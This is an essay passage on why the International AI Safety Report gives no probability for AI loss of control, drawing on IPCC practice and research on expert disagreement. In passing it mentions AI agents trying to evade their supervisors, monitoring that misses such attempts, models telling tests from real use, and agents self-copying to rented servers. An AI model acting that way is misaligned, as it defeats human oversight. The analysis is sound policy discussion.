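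This is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, and the reply is enough for policies that work tolerably well in every scenario. But anyone deciding on an expensive measure has to judge how seriously to take the dangerous scenarios, which in effect means assigning them a probability. Schneider therefore seems to have been right about such measures.

The dispute was also limited to emissions. The IPCC declined to give odds on those, but it did make probability judgments about how the climate would respond to them. In the same year as the exchange in *Nature*, the IPCC wrote in a passage headed *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities* that subjective judgments of likelihood were "unavoidable" for many important climatic events, especially those that some people might call dangerous. Climate researchers have since precisely defined tipping points in five parts of the climate system and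 asked experts how probable each would be at several levels of warming. Nobody had observed those events in modern times, so the experts' answers were degrees of belief.

Applied to AI, this approach would mean estimating the probability of loss of control with and without government regulation, but not the probability that governments regulate. The Report gives neither estimate. Climate scientists have physical models that link a given amount of carbon dioxide to a range of temperatures, and they can test those models against decades of measurements. Nothing similar links AI capabilities to loss of control, as Stephen Clare acknowledged. Experts can still give conditional probabilities without such a model, as the MIT study's panel did when it answered both with and without precautions, but critics will find them much harder to check.

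The 2026 edition's four scenarios for AI in 2030 are closer to the IPCC's emissions scenarios, because it describes all four as plausible and gives none a probability. Scenarios presented this way can be misread. Many researchers came to treat a very high-emission path as "business as usual", although its creators had never given it that likelihood. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* tried to estimate the missing probabilities. It compared the many possible emission paths generated by four models of the economy and climate with the emissions that each climate scenario requires, and concluded that the highest current scenario, SSP5-8.5, was unlikely for the second half of the century.

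Users still complain that climate scenarios come without probabilities. The EDHEC Climate Institute (2025), a research centre at a French business school, argues that this strongly limits what anyone can do with them, because policymakers can't tell a remote possibility from "a clear and present danger" and investors can't calculate an expected return. The institute concedes that ordinary financial scenarios often lack probabilities too, but their users can consult decades, sometimes centuries, of economic data to judge how extreme a scenario is. No such record exists for AI that matches people at most cognitive work, so readers of the 2026 edition have even less to judge by than investors who use climate scenarios.

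### What the 2007 sea-level range left out

Giving a number can mislead as well. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out rapid future changes in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, because the models of the time couldn't represent them. The IPCC disclosed this, adding that it couldn't exclude a larger rise and understood the ice too poorly to say how likely one was.

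Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, and three colleagues criticised the result later that year in a *Science* article, *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that the search for consensus had drawn attention to the expected outcomes, and that numerical estimates had then fixed those outcomes in policymakers' minds. They said governments also needed to understand the more extreme possibilities, which a consensus may exclude or play down. For example, a sea wall designed for a rise of at most 59 centimetres would be too low if the sea rose further.

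A defender of the Report could cite this case against giving a single consensus probability of catastrophe, which might well have hidden the views of both the people who expect disaster and the people who think the idea is silly. But the case can also be used against the Report. Readers overlooked the ice sheets because they had only a sentence of text, while everything around them had a range in centimetres. The 2026 edition has a similar layout. A reader who skims it for figures will find an estimate that AI may use 7.4% of US electricity in 2030, but no figure for loss of control.

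Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to describe the range of its members' views, especially where they had disagreed, and to give more weight to methods such as expert elicitation. Three years later, Mastrandrea and colleagues added some protection against false consensus to the IPCC's guidance. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay anchored to earlier versions of a report. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses the question. They also advise teams to decide where to describe a range of views and where to agree on one before any particular argument starts.

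With little effort, about thirty of the Report's writers could each write down a probability of loss of control by 2035, with and without new safeguards. Their anonymous answers would fit in a half-page table. The table wouldn't represent the field, and the disclaimer at the front of the Report would still apply. But the next team would then be unlikely to group the most worried people with the mildly worried ones without noticing, as may have happened between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

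The IPCC's solution for sea level, in its 2021 report, was to keep a "likely" range for the processes it understood and to state separately that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 couldn't be ruled out under very high emissions. It marked the second statement as a low-confidence finding. Engineers still don't get a probability for the 2 metres, but they know how high a sea wall might have to be.

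### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, could have taken a different approach. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists, and as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase the IPCC also uses. But the report doesn't adopt the IPCC's scales. It doesn't assign fixed meanings to words like "likely", rate confidence or give a probability of loss of control.

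The panel mostly describes whether risks are rising or falling. It writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as developers give them more freedom to act, and that using AI to write the code for new AI makes loss of control even more likely. It also writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". These phrases can fit a risk that grows from 0.01% to 0.1% as well as one that grows from 10% to 40%.

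The UN panel's preliminary report is less informative than the Report about expert disagreement over loss of control. The Report mentions that some experts consider loss of control implausible. The preliminary report describes the mechanisms, the weakness of current oversight and the laboratory evidence, but not the sceptics. It also lists seven examples of areas in which it can't yet draw confident scientific conclusions, including productivity, jobs, the environment, and biological and chemical misuse, but not loss of control. A reader could easily take this omission to mean that the science is settled, although the panel elsewhere calls keeping AI agents controllable an unsolved problem.

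The panel did use probabilistic forecasts in one field. For the effect of AI on the US economy, it reports published estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and then turns to a large elicitation of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. Their median was about 1.2% a year by 2030 for total factor productivity, which is roughly how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. If AI progressed rapidly, it rose to between 1.9% and 2.0%. (The panel's main text presents the 1.2% as AI's contribution and its footnote as total productivity growth, which aren't the same thing.)

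The elicitation's findings about why economists disagreed are more useful than its median forecast. Most of the disagreement was within scenarios rather than between them. Economists who assumed the same pace of AI progress still gave very different forecasts because they disagreed about how labour markets would absorb the technology. The statement "economists disagree about the effects of AI" would have left this out. A similar exercise on loss of control could show whether Ann and Bob differ mainly over how fast AI will improve or how well people will contain it.

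The panel also handles dissent more loosely than the Report's 2024 rules did. Its report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. That protects the members, but readers don't find out who objected to what, whereas the Report's rules allowed Ireland's nominee to have his complaint printed. A full treatment is perhaps too much to expect from a preliminary report. The United Nations (2026) has announced the panel's first comprehensive report for 2027, which leaves time to choose a likelihood scale and organise an expert elicitation.

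### How people read "very likely"

A scale helps only if readers understand it, and many don't. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues tested this on 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences in the style of the IPCC and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed.

One sentence that participants read said heat waves and heavy precipitation would "very likely" become more frequent, which the IPCC defines as a probability above 90%. According to Fordham University, only a small minority of participants gave a figure that high, and the vast majority put it at around 70%. Participants generally read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than it intended, and the results were similar across countries.

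When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the word, people understood the sentences better and distinguished more clearly between the terms. For the most extreme terms, the share of answers that matched the IPCC's definition doubled. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported on the science news site SciDev.Net that only 40% of people gave matching percentages even with the numbers printed. Budescu suggested to them that some people can't entirely suppress their own beliefs about an event when they read someone else's estimate. In earlier experiments on Americans, his team had found that interpretations varied with readers' ideology and their views on climate change. The printed numbers helped regardless of those views.

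Budescu presented these results at an IPCC meeting on communication in Oslo (Budescu, 2016). He wanted authors to print a probability range beside each term and to be free to narrow it when the data allowed, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)".

When readers take every likelihood to be closer to 50% than the author meant, they misjudge the risk of unlikely events proportionally more than that of likely ones. If an author means 90% and the reader understands 70%, the expected loss from a $1 trillion event falls by less than a quarter, from $900 billion to $700 billion. If the author means 10% and the reader understands 30%, the expected loss triples, from $100 billion to $300 billion. If the author means 0.1%, the reader could overestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred or more. A report on rare catastrophes therefore has a stronger reason to give numerical probabilities than a report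 on rising temperatures does, provided its authors have them.

Many readers will presumably take "very likely", in the 2026 edition's judgment on AI and phishing, to mean about 70%. Articles such as e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* also passed the 2025 edition's phrase "modest-likelihood risk" on to the general public unchanged, and that phrase is not on any standard likelihood scale.

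Unlike a likelihood term, "experts disagree about the likelihood" doesn't stand for any probability. Budescu's team didn't test this statement, but if people's own beliefs affect how they read a term with a range printed beside it, those beliefs should have even more influence when there is no range to contradict them. A minister who thinks loss of control is science fiction and one who is very worried about it can both read the statement as saying that some serious people agree with them.

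### Experts who conflict and experts who are vague

Experts can leave readers uncertain by agreeing on a vague estimate or by contradicting each other. Two forecasters might agree that the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%, or one might say 30% and the other 50%. The spread is the same in both cases. The Australian psychologist Michael Smithson, who also worked with Budescu on the study of IPCC language, suspected that people would mind the contradiction more than the vagueness.

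*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which participants generally preferred two sources who gave the same ambiguous message to two equally believable sources who contradicted each other, even when both pairs of messages were equally informative. Participants also found conflicting sources less credible than ambiguous ones. The statement "experts disagree" describes a conflict, so it may reduce readers' trust in the experts. "Experts agree that the probability is somewhere between A and B" might reduce it less.

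When the outcome in question was negative, however, Smithson's participants split almost evenly between preferring conflict and preferring ambiguity. Loss of control over AI is an extremely negative outcome, so his work gives no strong reason to expect readers of the Report to prefer a vague consensus.

Later experiments also produced mixed results. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* tested whether people treat one source who says 25% and another who says 75% as equivalent to a range of 25% to 75%. When participants chose between a smaller certain sum and a larger uncertain one, it made no detectable difference whether the uncertainty came from conflict or from vagueness. In other choices, participants were overwhelmingly averse to conflict. People may dislike conflicting experts mainly when they can see an alternative with less conflict, which a minister with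 only one report does not have.

The study closest to real decisions, *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, compared the decisions of insurers in the United States when groups of experts agreed on a range of probability and when each group gave its own precise figure. The Report's writers would face roughly this choice if they decided to print numbers. In several similar experiments, people made more pessimistic estimates when experts conflicted. If the same holds for AI, a sentence saying that experts disagree could make readers worry more and trust the experts less, an odd result for a report meant to give governments a shared base of evidence.

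Presenting a disagreement among experts as an agreed range would be worse than reporting the disagreement, even if readers find the conflict upsetting. If Ann thinks the probability is 1% and Bob thinks it is 20%, neither believes that every value between 1% and 20% is acceptable. Gajdos and Vergnaud, in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, discuss how hard it is to combine experts' opinions in a way that takes account of both the vagueness of each opinion and the conflict among them.

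But people who disagree about a probability may still agree on a lower bound. Ann and Bob, for example, both put the probability above 0.1%. Carol doesn't, so the Report would have to state what share of experts accept that bound. "Nine in ten of the experts surveyed put the risk above 0.1%" (an invented result) would be about as vague as "sufficiently likely to merit attention", but far more useful.

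None of these researchers tested how readers understand the Report. Budescu's participants were members of the public reading about the climate, and Gajdos and Vergnaud note that Smithson's were students. A minister's adviser has more time and training, and can phone one of the experts. A similar experiment on civil servants would be fairly easy to run. One group would read the 2026 edition's paragraph on loss of control as it stands, a second would read it with the spread of answers from a survey added, and a third would read it with "limited evidence, low agreement" added in the IPCC's style. The researchers would then ask all three groups how likely they thought loss of control was, how far they trusted the authors, and how much they would pay to prevent it.

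## How critics judged the choice

Little published criticism addresses the Report's lack of probabilities. The most detailed critical response known, Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), discusses the subject in one passage and otherwise criticizes the Report's whole approach. No named reviewer is known to have made the more specific complaints one might expect, such as that putting "implausible" next to "likely" makes speculation seem more credible than it is, or that "experts disagree" plays down a serious danger. Researchers have written far more about whether it helps to talk about AI catastrophe at all, usually without mentioning the Report. Their arguments are relevant to its wording, but applying them to it is an inference.

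The choice may have drawn little public criticism partly because many of the likely critics took part in the Report. The 2026 edition lists the Ada Lovelace Institute and SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, among its civil society reviewers, and SaferAI's Murray led one of its chapters. No published review of the Report by either organisation, or by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, has been found. An organisation that can comment on a draft has less need to criticise it in public, and outsiders can't see what the reviewers asked for.

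### A safety engineer's complaint

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works on system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in the whole arrangement of machines, people and procedures. His brief, published a week after the 2025 edition, quotes the Report's finding that the best available ways of managing AI risk offer "no quantitative risk estimation or guarantees" like those in other safety-critical fields. The finding didn't surprise him, but he thinks it should alarm policymakers. He thinks the Report looks for safety in the wrong place, but he doesn't conclude that Bengio should have supplied a number.

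Dobbe sees safety as a property of a whole system, so an AI model can't be safe on its own. A more accurate facial recognition program can do more harm in the wrong hands. An aviation weather model can be wrong without endangering anyone, because pilots get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes.

If he is right, a probability of loss of control means little until somebody describes the people and procedures around the AI. Suppose that an AI agent tries to get round its supervisors once in every 1,000 tasks, and that two companies each give it a million tasks a year. Each company then faces 1,000 attempts. One company's monitoring misses one attempt in 1,000, and the other's misses one in ten. The first lets through one attempt a year and the second lets through 100, although they use the same model. (All these figures are invented.)

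This is a reason to state the conditions behind an estimate, not to avoid estimates. Engineers who calculate the probability of a reactor accident also assume a particular plant and a particular way of running it. Dobbe's point about the "curse of flexibility" is harder to answer. Software has no physical limits to keep it simple, so it can grow until nobody understands what it should do, and he considers generative AI the extreme case. An engineer needs a list of the ways a system can fail in order to add them up, and nobody has such a list for a system that can attempt almost any task.

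Bengio could answer part of the complaint by pointing to the 2025 edition, whose section on managing risks mentions system safety and defines it to include organisations and human factors. Dobbe calls this encouraging, but he regrets that the executive summary omits it and finds the glossary's definitions of "system" and "safety" too narrowly technical. The 2026 edition went a little further by treating the deployment setting as a separate factor in loss of control.

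Dobbe also draws a policy conclusion without using probabilities. If a general-purpose system is too complex to analyse, he argues, the logical choice in many safety-critical settings may be a simpler one. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the AI, so the lack of a probability counts against deployment. A sceptical minister might instead treat it as a reason not to regulate. Dobbe's rule works best for a hospital or an airline that can choose a simpler tool. It is less helpful to a government deciding what to do about companies that are building the most general systems they can.

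### Does the wording flatter speculation?

Dobbe also objects that the Report does not discuss how complete its list of risks is or how the contributors settled on it. This matters for loss of control because listing a risk is a kind of endorsement. In the 2025 edition, Bengio gave one clause to the experts who find loss of control implausible and one to those who find it likely. A sceptic could fairly say that this made a claim about future machines, with little direct evidence behind it, one of three respectable positions. The Irish nominee's dissent about the "excessively negative" tone of the interim report is the closest any edition comes to this complaint.

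The best reply to the sceptic is that leaving out either group would have been less accurate. In the latest AI Impacts survey, many researchers gave estimates below 10% and many gave 25% or more. Whatever the sample's faults, neither group looks small enough to ignore. The sceptic is right that three clauses of similar length suggest three groups of similar size, but stating the sizes would fix that.

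*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, objects more broadly to tying AI safety closely to existential risk. The practice may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public the idea that the field is only about doomsday, and make people who reject the predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures in general. The last concern is a decent argument for the Report's wording. If the executive summary had opened with a 10% chance of extinction, a reader who found that absurd might have dismissed the chapters on fraud and hacking as well.

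A related criticism is that work on catastrophe crowds out work on harms that people already suffer. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that the current approach to AI safety neglects jobs and economic justice. This would be an unfair description of the Report. According to Dobbe's summary, the 2025 edition covers 13 kinds of risk, including loss of control and effects on the labour market. The Report's writers called the likely effect on labour markets "profound", according to Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published*. That is a more definite forecast than they gave for loss of control.

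But a report can cover present harms and still distract from them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the distraction argument, which depends on talk of existential risk having certain effects, such as more hype and investment, or companies steering public discussion towards the future. Each effect supports the argument only if it happens, is caused by the talk, and draws attention away from present harms. The paper is mostly sceptical, partly because many people who worry about existential risk also want oversight of current AI. It allows that some distraction could follow if a discussion is very abstract, concerns only AI systems that don't yet exist, and explicitly plays down current harms.

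The Report does poorly on the first of these conditions and well on the last. "Some consider it implausible" is a very abstract statement about risk. The chapters on loss of control discuss future systems, but they also describe laboratory tests of existing ones, and no edition plays down current harms. The objection has become somewhat stronger since the 2026 edition narrowed its scope, because loss of control now makes up a larger share of a shorter list of risks. But that is a complaint about scope, and publishing a probability wouldn't settle it. A low probability might even help these critics, since it would give governments a reason to focus on the other risks.

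### Does it give governments a reason to wait?

The opposite complaint is that the wording makes a serious danger sound like an open question. Changes in how the report describes the likelihood of loss of control may explain this complaint. The key points in the interim report's chapter on loss of control divide experts into three groups, and the middle group considers it a "low-likelihood" risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The 2025 edition changed "low" to "modest", and the merged group in the 2026 edition considers the risk "sufficiently likely" to merit attention.

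A careful reader of all three versions of the report would probably conclude that experts in the middle had become more worried. That may be true, since the median answer in AI Impacts' survey also rose between 2023 and 2024. But it is also possible that nobody changed their mind and a writer preferred the word "modest" to "low". A government could tell whether the alarm was growing from even a rough number for each year, but not from adjectives.

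The 2025 International AI Safety Report acknowledged the practical problem. In a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, it named two central challenges in managing AI risk, the first being that risks are difficult to prioritise when their severity and likelihood are uncertain. If the Report doesn't help an official divide a fixed budget between biological attacks and loss of control, the official will probably favour the risk that is easier to picture.

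Bengio answers the charge of encouraging delay by arguing that governments may need to prepare before the evidence is clear. The 2025 edition makes this point about loss of control, and the interim report gives a reason: if the risk is large, addressing it could require fundamental technical progress, and nobody knows whether that would take many years. If it took eight years and dangerous capabilities were 15 years away, governments could spend seven years finding out whether the sceptics are right. If the capabilities were only five years away, work started today would finish three years too late. The case for waiting therefore depends on when the capabilities arrive as well as whether they do, and experts disagree about both.

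*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio and other researchers published shortly after the 2025 edition, gives a more direct answer. They argue that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, although an event with a low probability and very high severity can be just as worrying as a more likely one. They note that opinions on the probability of losing control vary. They give no probability themselves, but argue that if companies build the systems they say they want to build, some scenarios that threaten humanity's whole future are difficult to dismiss.

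An argument from severity works only if a "low" probability is still above some minimum. At one in a billion, the expected loss from a $100 trillion disaster is $100,000, which is too little to justify a government programme. At 0.1%, it is $100 billion. Readers have to take it on trust from the phrase "difficult to dismiss" that the probability is high enough. The argument is therefore a better answer to someone who puts the risk at 1% than to someone who thinks it is practically zero.

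Two measures that came after the report's 2025 edition are also some evidence that governments can act on loss of control without an agreed probability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, which counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of frontier AI should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes loss of control as a systemic risk that companies have to assess and mitigate.

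However, these measures are fairly undemanding. They require companies to look for a danger and report it, but don't stop them from building anything. This roughly fits the idea that a missing probability matters least for undemanding precautions and most for demanding ones. The two examples show that governments can act even when told that experts disagree. They can't show whether hearing this keeps governments from doing more, and lawmakers in California and Brussels had plenty of other advice.

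### The case that the wording is accurate

The simplest defence is that experts disagree and nobody knows how to settle the disagreement. The interim report says in its key points that the disagreement is difficult to resolve because there is no agreed method for assessing how likely loss of control is or when the relevant capabilities might arrive. It also says that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI are too immature for good quantitative analysis. This is the closest that any edition comes to explaining why it gives no probability.

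This is a good explanation of why Bengio didn't offer a figure of his own, but not of why he left out other people's, because counting opinions doesn't require an agreed method for assessing the risk. The writers partly accepted this in the interim report. They said that because so little research assessed the risk, expert opinion could provide "alternative guidance", although it "cannot replace research". They then reported the opinions without saying how many experts held each. They also reported that several hundred researchers had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but were careful to add that the statement didn't explicitly mention loss of control.

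The lack of an agreed definition of loss of control also supports the choice. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, neither AI research nor other safety-critical industries offer enough of a basis for a common, clear and actionable definition. If one expert thinks of an agent that copies itself to a rented server for a week, and another thinks of a permanent loss of human power, the average of their probabilities describes neither event. The Report has its own definition, though, which a survey could print above the question. People would still interpret "no clear path to regaining control" differently, but their answers would vary less than they do now.

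Others defend the division of labour between scientists and governments. Alondra Nelson, one of the Report's senior advisers, told a panel with digital ministers that it aims to provide a "ground truth" by bringing evidence together and deliberately avoids prescribing policy, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*. She also called for more political will to act on the findings. These positions are consistent, but together they leave ministers with a difficult task, because political will usually needs a specific goal and the Report doesn't tell ministers how much to spend on loss of control.

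Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the 2025 edition, go further. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, argues that such forecasts are highly misleading. It is easier to see why a team might settle for words when at least two of the Report's contributors hold this view, though this doesn't show that they persuaded anyone.

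Almost all of these defenders have worked on the Report, so they know what its writers could have done, but they are hardly neutral. Their arguments are still mostly right. "Experts disagree about the likelihood" is true, and if Bengio had given a single number, he would have claimed knowledge that he didn't have. But a true statement can leave out what readers most need. A patient who is told that specialists disagree about an operation will still want to know whether the split is nine to one.

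### What reporters took from it

In early press coverage, the report's wording came across as a sign of disagreement or uncertainty among experts. In May 2024, CJME, a Canadian radio station, carried a Canadian Press story that began with experts who "can't agree on the risk the technology poses". Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* put the disagreement in its headline. Landi (2024), in the Independent's *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*, began with the benefits and dangers of AI, but the headline was about uncertainty.

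"Can't agree" is slightly stronger than what Bengio wrote, since people who disagree today may agree after more research. The Canadian story mentioned the consensus that existing AI posed no risk of loss of control, but only near the end. Someone who read the first two paragraphs would have learned that nobody knows whether AI will help or harm us.

None of the three articles mentioned the three groups of experts, which were missing from the interim report's executive summary. The 2025 summary included them, and Computer Weekly quoted the sentence about them almost in full. Reporters on a deadline read summaries, so a sentence giving probabilities would very likely have reached the newspapers too. Whether that is a reason to include one or leave it out depends on how much one trusts headline writers to report it accurately.

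The same edition also led to quite different news stories. Computer Weekly emphasized the uncertainty, reporting that the writers had refrained from definitive conclusions on each of the many risks. This was an exaggeration, because they were definite about what current systems couldn't do. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, emphasized the danger. It opened with the possibility that unchecked AI could increase the risk of mass unemployment, terrorism and humanity losing control of its creation, and mentioned the experts' different views of likelihood two paragraphs later. Editors differ in taste, but they would have had less room to choose their emphasis if the report had given probabilities.

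Knott used the experts' disagreement to describe the Report as a whole. In *2025 AI Safety Report*, his slides for a seminar at Victoria University of Wellington, he asked how the experts had decided what to include. He answered with their own statement that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". That is a fair reading, but it doesn't tell students which questions were major.

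The emphasis had shifted by 2026, when Aryamehr Fattahi's *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications* (2026), an analysis for the British think tank BISI, led with the rapid progress of AI and the failure of safeguards to keep up. The first three critical findings in its summary were that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse, that AI agents had placed in the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, and that models had learned to distinguish tests from real use. The legal blog Inside Privacy still reported, in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control "vary widely".

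The wording may not be the only cause of this shift, because AI had also become much more capable. But the 2026 executive summary no longer mentions the likelihood of loss of control, and its more memorable findings include percentages. Fattahi's choice is consistent with the worry that readers who skim for figures will notice the risks that can be counted and miss the others.

These articles show what reporters noticed but not how ministers responded. In the 2024 Computer Weekly article, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who was also one of Bengio's senior advisers, said that much remained unclear, but that public leaders should act on present harms such as bias and disinformation while preparing for more powerful AI. Her conclusion did not depend on probabilities, and she did not see disagreement about the future as a reason for delay. But she already knew the subject, and a minister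 who had read only the headline might not have reached the same conclusion.

### What researchers in Singapore did with the three groups

Other scientists have treated the disagreement as a problem to work on. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. The meeting produced Song, Xue and colleagues' *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which takes the Report as its starting point. In its section on loss of control, the *Singapore Consensus* quotes the 2025 edition's sentence about the three groups and concludes that this "diversity of opinion" shows a need for better methods of assessing the risk, to get more evidence and more consensus.

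This is the use Bengio hoped for when he wrote that mapping disagreements should motivate research. It is weaker as independent support for the wording, because Bengio sat on the conference's planning committee, and the writing coordinators included Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, who both worked on the 2025 edition. Siméon Campos of SaferAI and Mathias Kirk Bonde of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, also contributed. They took part as individuals, so their participation isn't evidence of either organisation's view of the Report's wording.

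Song and colleagues illustrate the diversity of opinion with an odd example, the statement in which AI company heads and researchers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Everyone who signed it was worried about that risk. The statement is also about how much attention the risk deserves, not how likely it is, so it can't show that experts disagree about the likelihood. A survey would have been a better example.

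Their practical advice is more useful. They say the main goal of risk assessment is to understand how severe and how likely a harm is. The Report's chapters on loss of control only half meet that standard. They recommend techniques that the nuclear and aviation industries already use, including probabilistic risk assessment and the Delphi method. Five months after the conference, the team from MIT and the University of Queensland began its Delphi survey of AI risks.

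They also suggest taking the most promising ways of controlling advanced AI and trying to quantify how likely each is to succeed. Their example is nested scalable oversight, on which a group at MIT had outlined a research programme. In this approach, a weaker AI system that people trust supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger still. If a chain has four links and each has a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain holds with probability

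0.9⁴ ≈ 66%,

provided that the links fail independently. At 99% per link, the figure is 96%. These inputs are invented, but researchers could estimate real ones by having AI systems play the supervisor and the supervised in games with a known winner.

Such a result would help answer whether safeguards will work, a question that divides experts. Ann and Bob could argue about a measured failure rate instead of comparing intuitions. But the result wouldn't be a probability of loss of control, because it would leave out whether anyone builds dangerous systems, whether companies use the method, and whether the games resemble reality.

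Progress on assessing the risk of loss of control has been slow enough that Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, again has a section on the subject.
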